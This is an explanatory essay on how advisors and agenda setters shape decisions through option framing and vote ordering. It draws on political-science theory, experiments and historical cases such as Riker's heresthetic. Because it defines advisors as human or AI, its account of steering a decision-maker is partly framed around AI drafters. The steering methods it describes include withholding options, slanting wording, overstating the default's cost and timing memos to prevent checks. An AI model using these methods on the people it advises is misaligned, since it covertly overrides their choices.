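# Agenda setting and option framing as sources of advisor power

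## What power lies in preparing the options someone else chooses from?

Agenda setting means choosing which questions and options a person or group will consider before deciding. Option framing is the way someone words, groups and arranges those options. Both tasks usually fall to people without the authority to decide, such as civil servants who brief a minister, staff who write for a president, or a committee that prepares bills for a parliament. Political scientists have argued since about 1960 over how much power this work gives them and how to measure it.

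The decision-maker is the person or body with formal authority to choose. An advisor is anyone, human or AI, who prepares a decision without having authority to make it. Advisors usually do this through an option memo, a document that sets out a problem and the courses of action the decision-maker is to choose from. The courses of action that reach the decision-maker form the option set. Agenda control is power over which options the decision-maker considers, in what order, and against which alternatives. Its bluntest form is gatekeeping, the power to keep a proposal from being considered at all. Every decision also has a default, which is what happens if the decision-maker adopts no proposal. The default is usually the status quo, but it can be a large change, as when a budget lapses or a treaty expires.

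### Wants, beliefs and options

An advisor who wants a particular outcome can try to change the decision-maker's preferences, her beliefs, or the options she chooses from. Changing the options is the least familiar of the three.

A transport minister must decide what to do about a junction where drivers keep crashing. If she saw every serious proposal, she would rank a roundabout first, traffic lights second and a lower speed limit third. Her official prefers the lights. He could try to change what she wants by persuading her that pedestrian safety should matter more to her than traffic flow. He could also try to change what she believes by telling her that roundabouts fail on roads of this width, but that is risky if she knows an engineer who could correct him. Or he can write a memo that offers only the lights and the speed limit, with accurate costs and accident figures for each. She picks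 the lights. He has written nothing false, nobody has argued for the lights, and she has chosen correctly, by her own ranking, from the options he gave her.

If the official had left out the lights as well, he could have got the speed limit, provided the minister prefers a lower limit to leaving the junction alone. More generally, suppose she ranks the options x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, all above the default d. An advisor with complete control of the option set can obtain any xᵢ by withholding every option she ranks above it. He cannot obtain anything she ranks below d, because she will decline it and let the default stand. The default is therefore the worst outcome he can leave her with, and the distance between it and her favourite option measures how much room he has.

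The argument makes strong assumptions. The minister must not think of the missing options herself, send the memo back for more, or hear from anyone else. If she drove through a roundabout in the next town that morning, she might think of that option herself, and the official's plan could fail.

Leaving roundabouts out of the memo can influence the minister's choice even if she holds no view about them. It is enough that they never occur to her, and then there is no claim about roundabouts for her or anyone else to check. Omission can also lead her to believe that lights and a speed limit are the only options, and if the memo's heading reads "the available options", the memo contains a falsehood.

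### Schattschneider's claim

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" (passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise). Teams in a college debate accept the motion before they start, he wrote, but political opponents can rarely agree on what the issues are, because whoever decides that gains an advantage. For example, landlords might want a city council to discuss subsidies for tenants who cannot pay, while tenants want it to discuss a cap on rents, and whichever side gets its question on the agenda has an advantage before the debate begins.

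Schattschneider thought this could happen without anyone scheming. Every organisation handles some conflicts readily and others hardly at all, a tendency he called the mobilization of bias. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, quotes his summary: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out."

Schattschneider asserted that defining the options is the supreme instrument of power, but he did not test the claim. Lukes, a social theorist, argues that the supreme exercise of power is getting people to have the desires you want them to have, through control of information, the mass media and upbringing. He may well be right about whole societies. But an advisor has no control over a minister's schooling or newspapers, so the options he puts in her memos are probably his strongest instrument, for as long as she depends on those memos.

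### The second face of power, and how to see it

Schattschneider's idea became part of the study of power through a debate about New Haven, Connecticut. Robert Dahl had examined decisions there on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and asked whose proposals prevailed. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded in *Who Governs?* (1961) that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that this method covers only open disputes. They argued that power has a second face, which people exercise when they confine public decisions to matters that do not threaten them. "Decisions and Nondecisions" (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) called this practice nondecision-making and described how people keep decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Stone (2006)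 describes their argument as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist, that broadened the view of how people practice politics.

In the junction example, a researcher who tallied the minister's decisions would record that the minister chose the lights over the speed limit, but the roundabout would not appear in the tally.

The official does not have "power" under the strict definitions in the 1963 article. A has power over B only if their values conflict and B complies for fear of a severe deprivation that A threatens, and the official threatens nothing. His conduct is closest to what Bachrach and Baratz call manipulation, in which A disguises his demand and B does not notice it. They class manipulation as force because the target has no choice about what to do. That fits the minister badly, since she still chooses, though from a shorter list. Writers on agenda control generally use "power"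 more loosely, to mean a dependable ability to change the outcome, and the official has power in that sense.

The standard objection is that researchers cannot study a decision that never arose. When a citizen keeps quiet because he expects to lose, critics said, there is no event to observe. Wolfinger made this objection most forcefully in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971). He wrote that no scholar, including those who coined the term, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He said the necessary data were "difficult to gather or wholly unobtainable", and that even the obtainable data supported no sensible conclusion about who held power. He also thought the concept had become too broad to be useful. *Power and Poverty* (1970), Bachrach and Baratz's later book on Baltimore, classed the main business association's warm support for racial integration as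 a nondecision because it helped maintain the split between middle-class and militant black residents. If both helping and blocking a cause count as suppression, it is hard to say what observation would be evidence against the theory.

This second complaint seems right, but there are better answers to the complaint about observability. Bachrach and Baratz had conceded in 1963 that a nondecision is "not visible to the naked eye", but held that a researcher can discern both the latent issue and the bias that works against it. By 1970 they were telling researchers to look for grievances, including those voiced outside the political system that never reach its agenda. If there are none, they argued, the researcher should presume that people agree with the way things are.

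Frey (1971), in *Comment*, proposed first establishing, from theory or from comparison with other places, what attempts at influence one would expect, and then looking for whatever prevented those that are missing. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known study of this kind. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both had filthy air, but East Chicago legislated against it in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. Because East Chicago acted so much earlier, Gary's delay needs explaining. Crenson attributed much of it to the dominance of a single company, U.S. Steel, which hardly had to enter the debate.

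Lukes thought that relying on grievances to detect power was too restrictive, because people may not complain when they can imagine no alternative. Treating their silence as agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) partly conceded this, suspecting that they had defined interests too narrowly by relying on what people themselves feel. But the concession makes evidence harder to find, because a researcher must now identify interests that people do not know they have. Lukes maintains that evidence can support or refute the hypotheses behind such claims, though this is much easier to defend for a junction than for a society.

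The difficulty is smaller for option memos, though. The minister has no grievance about the roundabout, so a search for grievances would find nothing, just as Lukes warns. But anyone can show her the roundabout and ask whether she would have wanted it. Earlier drafts and consultants' reports may still list it, and a second drafter can draw up his own options for the same problem. These checks aren't available to someone studying why a whole city never discussed its air pollution.

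### Where a drafter acts

Leaving out the roundabout used only one of the openings that the official's job gives him. There are eight, roughly in the order in which the work goes:

1. Stating the question. "How can we make this junction safe?" admits a roundabout. "Which signals should we install?" does not.
2. Finding options. The drafter decides whom to ask and when to stop looking. Nobody needs to suppress an idea that nobody went to find.
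3. Dropping options. Out of nine ideas, three go to the minister, and the drafter picks the grounds for cutting: cost, law, delay, or what he thinks she will stand for.
4. Grouping. He can list three makes of traffic light as three options beside one roundabout, or tie the roundabout to an unpopular road charge so that she must take both or neither.
5. Describing. "Nine crashes in ten here injure nobody" and "one crash in ten injures someone" report the same fact. When such a change of wording changes the choice, psychologists call it a framing effect.
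6. Ordering. Some option comes first and some option stands in the middle. In a committee, the order also settles which proposal members vote on against which.
7. Naming the default. The drafter writes the paragraph on what happens if the minister does nothing.
8. Timing. A memo that arrives the evening before the funding expires leaves her no time to ask for another option.

An official can combine these openings. The decision-maker will accept only options that look better than doing nothing, so an official who makes doing nothing look worse than it is widens the range she will accept. If he writes that the ministry must close the junction unless she chooses one of his options, even the speed limit looks attractive. If he also sends the memo late, she has no time to find out whether the ministry would really have to close it.

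These methods also differ in how much evidence they leave. Stopping a search early leaves almost none, but a dropped option may survive in a draft, and anyone can compare a slanted description with the figures behind it.

### One chooser or many

A single executive can rank options consistently, and if she knows all of them and keeps to her ranking, the order in which she reads them should not matter. She is vulnerable because she depends on what reaches her. She has little time and few sources of information, and often one person writes the memo that lists her options. She can protect herself by sending the memo back or calling someone else, and she needs no one's permission to do either.

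Whoever controls a voting body's procedure can influence the result even when the members are fully informed. Each member may rank the options consistently, yet one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. In such a majority cycle, no option beats all the others, so the result can depend on which votes the chair calls first. The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for winning by restructuring the choice in this way, without changing anyone's preferences. Rules that let members vote only on what a committee sends them can also keep them from choosing an option they know is missing.

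On the other hand, it is hard to hide an option from a parliament, because it has hundreds of members with their own sources, and some of them want the roundabout. Concealment therefore works better on a minister, while control of procedure works better on an assembly. Both can work on a cabinet, which reads memos and also bargains as a group.

### Influence without bad intent

Every memo leaves something out. An official advising a minister on a road junction could propose a bridge, a tunnel, a police post or a speed camera, and she employs him partly so that she does not have to read about them all. An AI system that drafts three options for her also discards the rest.

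Suppose the roundabout is missing from her options and she would have chosen it. The official may have wanted the lights, misread a land survey, or never thought of a roundabout. He may also have remembered that she lost a by-election over the last one she approved, and concluded that she would not want another. The effect on her choice is the same in every case. Bachrach and Baratz, writing about cities, said their main concern was how the defenders of the status quo exercised power and with what effects, rather than whether they did so consciously.

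An official may choose which options to present by guessing what the minister wants, an example of what the political theorist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the rule with a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will probably like. Congress passes them all, but it would be a mistake to infer that he has power over Congress. Similarly, a minister may approve every memo because her official steers her or because he has learned to follow her wishes, and her approvals alone don't show which. Telling the two apart requires finding out what he left out and whether she would have wanted it, though even that wouldn't establish why he left it out.

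## Can the person who orders a group's votes get any result they want?

The person who orders the votes can often choose among several results, and under some conditions can get any result. This power comes mainly from majority cycles, which can occur even in a very small committee.

Suppose a three-member council committee, rather than the minister, decides what to do about the junction. Anna ranks the roundabout first, then the lights, then the speed limit. Ben's order is lights, speed limit, roundabout, and Carl's is speed limit, roundabout, lights. Anna and Carl prefer the roundabout to the lights, Anna and Ben prefer the lights to the speed limit, and Ben and Carl prefer the speed limit to the roundabout. This is a majority cycle, so whatever the committee picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

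The chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. She can get any of the three by holding it back for the last vote. If she starts with the roundabout against the lights, the roundabout wins and then loses to the speed limit. If she starts with the roundabout against the speed limit, the speed limit wins and then loses to the lights. If she starts with the lights against the speed limit, the lights win and then lose to the roundabout.

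Some committees have no cycle. If the members disagree only about how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to his own favourite, then the middle member's favourite beats every other amount. If everyone votes honestly, it wins under any ordering, so a chair who wanted a different result would have to keep it off the ballot.

### McKelvey's theorem

Proposals usually differ in more than one respect. Suppose the committee must settle two amounts, one for roads and one for buses. Each proposal is then a point on a map, and each member prefers proposals closer to their own ideal point. Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that in this setting the cycles cover the whole map, unless some point can survive a vote against every other, which almost never happens. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities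 in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended this result to any continuous preferences, provided that no two members' preferences coincide locally.

In both settings, a chain of majority votes links almost any two points. A chair who controls the agenda can therefore lead the committee from any starting point to her own ideal point, however extreme. She can even lead it to a policy that every member likes less than some available alternative.

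The proof is easiest to see with three members. The chair draws a straight line through the ideal points of two of them and reflects the current proposal across it. The reflected point is exactly as far from each of the two members' ideal points as the current proposal is, so both will vote for a point just short of it, which is slightly closer to them. The chair can always find a pair whose line has the current proposal and the centre of the membership on the same side. Reflecting the proposal across that line moves it further from the centre. If the centre is at distance r from the line and the proposal is at distance h, the reflection increases the square of the proposal's distance from the centre by 4rh.

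She repeats this with one pair after another, and policy moves outwards. Once it is far enough out, a majority will prefer almost anything more central, including the policy she wanted all along, so she then proposes that policy.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the conditions the chair needs to get any result she wants, most of which McKelvey had already recognised. She must know every member's preferences. Members must notice even tiny differences between proposals and vote according to those differences. In each vote, they must choose whichever of the two proposals they prefer, without considering later votes. The chair must also be free to call any number of votes, in any order, on proposals as far apart as she likes.

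### The flying club

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe trying agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, which had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of what kinds. Preliminary meetings had narrowed the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about which of these to choose. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

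Nobody can hold a separate vote on every pair among several hundred fleets. Instead, the agenda splits the options into two sets, members vote on which set to keep, and the remaining options are split again. The drafter decides where to split, and to do that well he has to predict how members will vote between sets. Plott and Levine allowed for three rules. A member might vote for the set that contains his favourite, the set that does not contain his least favourite, or the set whose options are worth more to him on average.

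These rules can conflict. Suppose a pilot values four fleets at 10, 8, 7 and 0, and the first vote sets the best and worst against the middle two. If he chooses the group containing his favourite, he votes for the first pair. If he avoids the worst fleet or compares averages (5 against 7.5), he votes for the second. He may therefore help eliminate his favourite fleet in the first vote because the drafter grouped it with the worst one.

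The club chose the fleet that Plott and Levine had designed the agenda to produce. But one meeting proves little, because nobody knows what the same members would have chosen under another agenda, so Plott and Levine then ran committee experiments in a laboratory. They concluded that within a range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the agenda's influence.

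### Voters who look ahead

In the junction example, suppose the chair wants the speed limit. She announces that the committee will vote first between the roundabout and the lights, and then between the winner and the speed limit. Anna likes the roundabout best and the speed limit least. She can see that the roundabout would lose to the speed limit but the lights would beat it, so she votes for the lights in the first round. Ben also votes for the lights, and they win both votes.

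The chair can plan for this too. If she puts the lights against the speed limit first and saves the roundabout for the second vote, members will see that a vote for the lights is really a vote for the roundabout, since the roundabout beats the lights. Ben and Carl both prefer the speed limit to the roundabout, so they vote for the speed limit and she gets it. With a cycle of three options, then, she can still get the same results when members look ahead, but she needs a different agenda to get them.

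With more options, some results are out of reach. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, a 1981 conference paper published in 1984, Shepsle and Weingast studied majority rule when everyone acts strategically. They found that the way a body builds its agenda constrains what it can decide. Their result uses the idea of covering. Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B, and every policy that a majority prefers to A is also one that a majority prefers to B. If the chair must fix the agenda in advance and members look ahead, she cannot get any policy that the default covers.

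Suppose the person ordering the votes wants a policy t that loses to the default d in a straight vote. She needs a third policy s that beats d but loses to t, which she can use as a threat. She proposes t first and s second. Members who would rather keep d know that they will get s if they reject t, so they accept t. But if d covers t, everything that beats d also beats t, so no such threat exists. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) showed that the set of results she can get may be even smaller.

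### The pull towards the centre

Feld and colleagues asked how far a chair could move policy even if members did not look ahead. They used a measure called the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line is a line across the map with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side of it. For a committee of three, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle of their ideal points. Its centre marks the middle of the membership, and its radius r measures how far the members are from having an unbeatable policy. When r is zero, the centre beats every other policy.

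From any default, the chair can reach any point closer to the centre in at most two votes, whether or not members look ahead. Moving policy outwards is harder, because each vote can increase its distance from the centre by at most 2r, where r is the yolk's radius. If r is 1, a chair who wants to go from distance 2 to distance 20 needs at least nine votes, and in practice more, since policy would have to swing back and forth across the map in ever wider jumps.

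Ordinary rules tighten these limits. If members look ahead and the agenda is fixed, the chair can move the outcome at most 4r further out than the default. British and American parliamentary procedure normally brings in the default at the last vote, so the winner has to beat it, which cuts the limit to 2r. A custom against drastic proposals also restrains her. Feld and colleagues worked out the case where r is 1 and no proposal may lie more than 6 units from the current policy. At distance 2, the chair can gain the full 2 units in one vote. At distance 10 she gains about 0.6, and at distance 30 only 0.2.

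How much this matters depends on the size of real yolks. Feld and colleagues expect them to be small compared with the spread of members' opinions, and probably to shrink as a group grows. If so, McKelvey's theorem is true of a parliament but is of little use in predicting what its leaders can do in an afternoon of voting. The political theorist Gerry Mackie (2003) goes further and argues that democrats have little reason to worry about cycling and agenda control. Small committees are different because a group of three can have a large yolk and is big enough for a cycle.

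### A setter who adapts to each vote

Shepsle and Weingast's limit applies to an agenda fixed in advance, but many chairs decide what to propose next after seeing how the last vote went. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agenda setter of this kind. She proposes a policy, members vote on it against the current default, the winner becomes the new default, and she proposes again, for a known number of rounds. Members consider later rounds when they vote, and she cannot make promises or threats that she would not want to carry out when the time came.

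Their example has four policies. The setter ranks them w, x, y, z, and the initial default is z, her least favourite. Three voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

Majorities prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x, but all three voters prefer z to w. With a fixed agenda, the best result the agenda setter can get is x. She gets it by proposing x first and y second, since voters who reject x would end up with y. She has no threat that would make voters accept w, because z covers w (only y beats z, and y also beats w).

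If the agenda setter can adapt and has three rounds, she proposes y, then x, then w. In each round, she proposes the policy she likes best among those that beat the current default, as if that round were the last. Voters can work out where each vote leads.

| Round | Default | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x | 1 and 3 |
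| 2 | y | x | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | x | w | w | x | 1 and 3 |

In the first row, if y fails, z is still the default with two rounds left, and the setter can use those rounds to move from z to y and then to x. If y passes, she can use them to move from y to x and then to w. The vote on y is therefore in effect a choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. Voter 1 votes for y although he likes it least of the four options, and in the next round voter 3 does the same with x.

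The result is w, although all three voters would rather have stayed at z. They could have done so by rejecting every proposal, but only if they trusted one another to keep rejecting through the last round. In that round the setter would propose y, which voters 2 and 3 both prefer to z. Voter 1, whose favourite is z, can foresee this, so he settles for w, his second choice. The setter can also skip the intermediate steps and propose w in the first round. Voters 1 and 3 will accept it because they would otherwise get x.

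Ali and colleagues proved that this works if and only if the members' and setter's preferences are manipulable, meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority prefer to it. If the list of policies is finite and nobody's ranking has ties, she then gets her favourite from any default, as long as the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. In the example, she would get y with one round, x with two and w with three.

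If preferences are not manipulable, the agenda setter can get stuck at a policy she dislikes because no majority will replace it with anything she likes better. She might then do better with a fixed agenda than a flexible one, because a fixed agenda would commit her to a threat that she would not carry out if she were free to choose.

Preferences are almost always manipulable when policies vary along three or more dimensions and members prefer policies closer to their ideal points. They are also manipulable when members divide a sum of money or when the setter can attach payments or local projects to a proposal. In the latter case, three rounds are enough under majority rule. A setter may therefore gain by adding issues to a simple question. When there are only a few options, some combinations of rankings are manipulable and others are not.

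The deadline matters just as much. Voters accept y in the first round because they know what will happen in the last. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models by Diermeier and Fong (2011) and by Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in which the group can reopen the question indefinitely and the setter's power is much weaker. The setter does best with a moderate number of rounds and has a reason to invent a deadline if no natural one exists.

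This theorem is compatible with Feld and colleagues' result, although the two seem to contradict each other. The setter's final policy is one she could reach through a chain of proposals, one per round, each of which beats the one before. If members prefer policies closer to their own ideal, each step can move policy outwards by at most 2r. When the yolk is small, a setter with extreme views will eventually get her way, but she may need far more rounds than any legislature would give her. A setter with moderate views may need only two or three.

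The model also assumes that one person makes all the proposals, that everyone knows everyone else's ranking, and that voters reason backwards without mistakes. Real committees rarely meet all three conditions. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy. That fits the theorem, but chairs can also refuse to bring a bill forward, so their influence may come from that power instead.

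### Committees in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets both the rules and the members' preferences, and can change one while holding the other fixed. The economist Thomas Palfrey reviewed several decades of such experiments in *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014). He writes that they were arguably the first to provide more than circumstantial evidence that procedures matter in committee decisions. He also reports that abstract theories predicted the decisions well in some cases but not in others, depending on the members' preferences and on details of procedure.

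*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) found that the order of votes can matter even where standard theory predicts it won't. In its experiment, committees of three students voted on three separate proposals, each of which gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. Selfish members would vote down all three in any order, so a chair who controls only the order should gain nothing.

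The 225 participants behaved differently. They could not talk or make binding deals, but many voted for an early proposal in the hope that the member who gained from it would return the favour. When a chair set the order and everyone could see the votes, members supported proposals that would lose them points 75% of the time if the proposal came first, 51% if second and 28% if third. With secret ballots, the figures were 45%, 32% and 20%. The chairs saw the advantage of going first and put their own proposal first in 61% of cases, and more often as the rounds went on.

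Some members punished this, but only mildly. With open votes, the member whose proposal came last supported the first proposal 60% of the time if it was the chair's and 76% if it was another member's. The gap was wider with secret ballots, at 19% for the chair's proposal and 48% for another member's. But the member whose proposal came second, who could still hope to gain, supported the chair more often than an ordinary member. Under secret ballots, chairs also returned favours more often than other members did, so they did not take full advantage of their position.

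Fischbacher and Schudy suggest that members may have been tolerant because a lottery chose the chair, who had to pick some order. People might mind more if a chair rearranged an existing agenda. The experiment also depended on members knowing one another's preferences. In an earlier experiment by Alessandra Casella, in which preferences were private, chairs used the order to signal their own priorities rather than to build coalitions.

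### Who drafts the chair's agenda

A clerk or official who drafts the agenda has the chair's power only as long as the chair follows the draft. To use that power, the drafter most needs to know how the members rank the options. All of these theorems assume that the setter knows this, and staff who phone members before a meeting can often find out more than the chair knows. The drafter also decides which options are grouped in a single vote, which is how a flying club's popular fleet could be eliminated in an early vote.

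The drafter's power depends a great deal on whether he can still write motions once voting has begun. If he circulates a fixed agenda a week ahead, members can work out where it leads, and he cannot get any result that the default covers. If he sits beside the chair and writes the next motion after each vote, he may escape that limit. He can be influential in either case without having extreme aims. Moving a committee towards the middle takes at most two votes, and an official who uses his position to choose among moderate results will rarely have to propose anything that looks odd.

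Members can protect themselves with a rule that the last vote must be between the surviving proposal and the original default. In the four-policy example, this would stop the setter from getting w, because all three voters prefer z to w. The best she could get is y, the only policy that beats z. Voters 2 and 3 would be better off than under w, but Voter 1 might well oppose the rule because y is his last choice.

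## How does raising a new issue split a winning majority?

People who agree on one issue often disagree on others. Someone who expects to lose a vote can therefore pick an issue that divides the winning side and get members to weigh it in the same decision. If enough of the majority care about the new issue, and few of the minority switch sides, the majority breaks up even though nobody has changed their mind about the original question.

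William Riker, who brought game theory into American political science, made this manoeuvre central to what he called heresthetic. His paper *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (1984) defined heresthetic as "the method and art of influencing social decisions", and described it as the continual invention, revision and elimination of alternatives. In real politics, people who fear losing keep adding options, whereas simple models of voting start from a fixed list. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that cycles and manipulation prevent election results from revealing any popular will. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) explains that Riker also thought a clever politician could occasionally redirect a whole country by raising an issue that broke up the old alliances.

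Riker's *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) covers three devices. The first is agenda control. The second is strategic voting, as when Anna voted for the lights even though she preferred the roundabout. The third is manipulation of dimensions, which usually means introducing a new consideration. Drew, Endo and Noguchi define a dimension in *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation* as a discrete way of looking at a matter, one that appeals to tastes people already have.

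A rhetorician tries to change what people want, while a heresthetician takes their wants as given and changes which of them bear on the vote. The two overlap in practice, because somebody has to convince members that the new issue is relevant. Riker's last book, on the campaign to ratify the US Constitution, dealt with both, and Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle call heresthetic "in essence a strategy of rhetoric" in *William Harrison Riker*.

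### Six votes against three

Suppose a council of nine is about to vote on the roundabout. As long as members think only about traffic, six are for it and three against. An opponent then points out that the roundabout would take land from the allotments next to the road. This was true all along, but nobody had thought about it.

A positive number in the table means the member likes what the roundabout does on that issue. Each member adds the two numbers and votes for the roundabout if the total is above zero.

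| Members | Traffic | Allotments | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3 | 0 | +3 | For |
| 3 | +3 | −5 | −2 | Against |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | −4 | Against |
| 1 | −3 | +4 | +1 | For |

The roundabout now loses by five votes to four. Three supporters have left, and one opponent, who has wanted the allotments gone for years, has joined. If a second opponent had felt the same way, the roundabout would have won five to four. Whoever raises the issue must therefore estimate how it will affect both sides.

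The six can respond by moving the roundabout a few metres to spare the allotments. That removes the second issue from the decision, and they win six to three again. Their opponents may then look for a third issue, since under McKelvey's theorem almost every winning proposal can lose to some rival.

### A majority that split itself

In the best-documented case in Riker's 1984 article, a new issue split a winning majority by accident. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, the leading plan was for the national legislature to elect the president. On 26 July the delegates approved it by six states to three, with one divided. Connecticut and New Jersey, two of the smaller states, voted for it.

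On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported the plan, moved that the two houses should elect the president in a joint ballot. The small states had won equal representation in the Senate a month earlier. If the houses voted separately, the Senate could block a candidate, but in a joint ballot the large states' representatives would outnumber everyone else. Rutledge's motion passed seven to four and revived the quarrel between large and small states.

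Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who wanted a president independent of the legislature, saw his chance and moved that electors chosen by the people elect the president. Connecticut and New Jersey now voted with him, but the motion lost five to six. When he proposed electors without saying who would choose them, the vote tied. The question went to a committee full of his allies, which designed the electoral college, and the Convention adopted it nine to two.

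Riker describes this as a majority cycle, but the cycle is incomplete. Election by the legislature had beaten electors, and the joint ballot had beaten separate ballots, but electors only tied with the joint ballot. Riker's account of the split is better supported, because recorded votes from before and after Rutledge's motion show two states leaving Rutledge's side.

### Magnuson and the nerve gas

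In 1970 the US Defense Department planned to ship nerve gas from the Japanese island of Okinawa, then under American control, to the north-western United States. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington state, wanted to stop the shipment. His constituents had reason to object, but senators from other regions had little reason to care where in the country the gas went, and some may have been glad that it wasn't going to their own states.

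Magnuson raised the Senate's constitutional role in making treaties. The United States was negotiating the return of Okinawa to Japan, and the Senate had insisted on having a say. Magnuson argued that moving the gas was part of a bargain the president was making with Japan without the Senate. Senators who were indifferent to the gas now had to consider whether to let the president bypass them, and an amendment against the shipments passed.

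Riker uses the case as an example of a new dimension, and it fits the definition well. Magnuson only had to persuade his colleagues that the shipment affected a power they already valued, not that nerve gas was dangerous or that Washington state deserved special treatment. The evidence is his speech and the vote that followed, but nobody polled the senators before he spoke, so the size of his effect is unknown. Some may have already disliked the shipment and found the treaty argument a respectable reason to oppose it.

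### Lincoln's question at Freeport

Abraham Lincoln was trying to take Stephen Douglas's Senate seat when they debated at Freeport, Illinois, on 27 August 1858. Douglas was a Democrat with presidential ambitions, and his party needed both northern and southern votes. Lincoln asked him whether the people of a US territory could lawfully exclude slavery before it became a state.

If Douglas said no, he would offend Illinois voters who wanted settlers to decide for themselves, and if he said yes, he would offend southern Democrats, who held that the Constitution protected slavery in the territories. He said yes, arguing that slavery could not survive without local laws to support it. He kept his Senate seat, but in 1860 the southern Democrats ran their own candidate for president, and Lincoln won with about 40% of the popular vote.

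In Riker's reading, Lincoln used slavery to divide a coalition that had held together on other issues. Lincoln's question, Douglas's answer and the split two years later are all on record, but the evidence that the exchange caused the split is weak. In the *Second Debate*, Douglas replied that Lincoln had heard him answer the question "a hundred times from every stump in Illinois". Southern leaders also had another reason to distrust Douglas, because he had recently fought their attempt to admit Kansas as a slave state. At most, Lincoln drew attention to a disagreement that was already public.

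The party's split also did not change who won in 1860 by dividing the vote. Lincoln won outright majorities in enough northern states that he would still have had an electoral college majority if every vote cast against him had gone to a single opponent. A united Democratic party might have campaigned better and won more votes, but that is harder to test.

### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House of Representatives was considering federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's decisions against segregated schools. He argued that the government should not pay for segregated buildings, and that they would be in the wrong places once schools were desegregated. In March, the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, warned that Powell would probably kill school aid unless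 he withdrew the amendment.

The new issue was race. Many southern Democrats wanted money for schools but would not vote for a bill that penalised segregation. Opponents of federal aid could therefore divide its supporters by backing Powell's amendment. On 5 July the House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 (Voteview roll-call database, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). A motion to substitute the Eisenhower administration's programme then failed by 158 to 262 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 123*). The House finally rejected the amended bill by 194 to 224.

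Riker's explanation requires three groups, none of them a majority:

- Northern supporters of aid preferred the amended bill to the original, and the original to no bill.
- Southern supporters preferred the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended one.
- Opponents of all aid preferred no bill to either version.

The original bill would then have beaten no bill, because both groups of supporters wanted it. The amended bill lost to no bill because the southerners joined the opponents. Whether there was a true majority cycle depends on which version the opponents disliked more. If they preferred the amended version, they voted honestly for Powell's amendment and there was a cycle. If they preferred the original, it could have beaten both alternatives, and they defeated it by voting strategically for the amended version, which they liked even less.

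The vote totals don't show why members supported the amendment. At least 31 members voted for it but not for the amended bill, since 225 supported the first and only 194 the second. Some may have backed the amendment to defeat the bill, as The Harvard Crimson suggested in 1963 when it described conservative Republicans "gleefully" joining in. But a member who opposed all federal aid could also sincerely believe that any aid should go only to integrated schools, and he would have cast the same two votes.

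The biggest gap in the evidence is that the House never voted on whether to pass the original bill. If it would have failed anyway, the amendment did not change the outcome. Four years later the House adopted a similar Powell amendment by 218 to 181, as Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136* shows, and passed the school bill the same day. A school bill could therefore pass the House with such an amendment, but this House had more northern Democrats, so its vote does not prove that the 1956 bill would have failed without one.

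### Mackie's objection

Gerry Mackie re-examined each of Riker's cases and rejected them all. In *New dimensions* (2003), the chapter that sums up this work, he says that Riker must show manipulation to be frequent, harmful and irremediable. If manipulation is rare, we can learn little from it about ordinary democratic decisions. It may do no harm if it merely lets a different reasonable majority win. Any harm need not last if the losers can reopen the question or amend the proposal, as the council did by moving the roundabout.

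Mackie argues that Riker kept changing his position on how often cycles occur. In 1958 Riker thought cycles were common but went undetected. When the evidence suggested they were rare, he replied that politicians create them on the issues that matter most. In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, Mackie says that real people's rankings resemble one another at least mildly, and that reasonable voting rules then tend to pick the same winner. That gives a manipulator fewer opportunities than examples with evenly opposed groups suggest.

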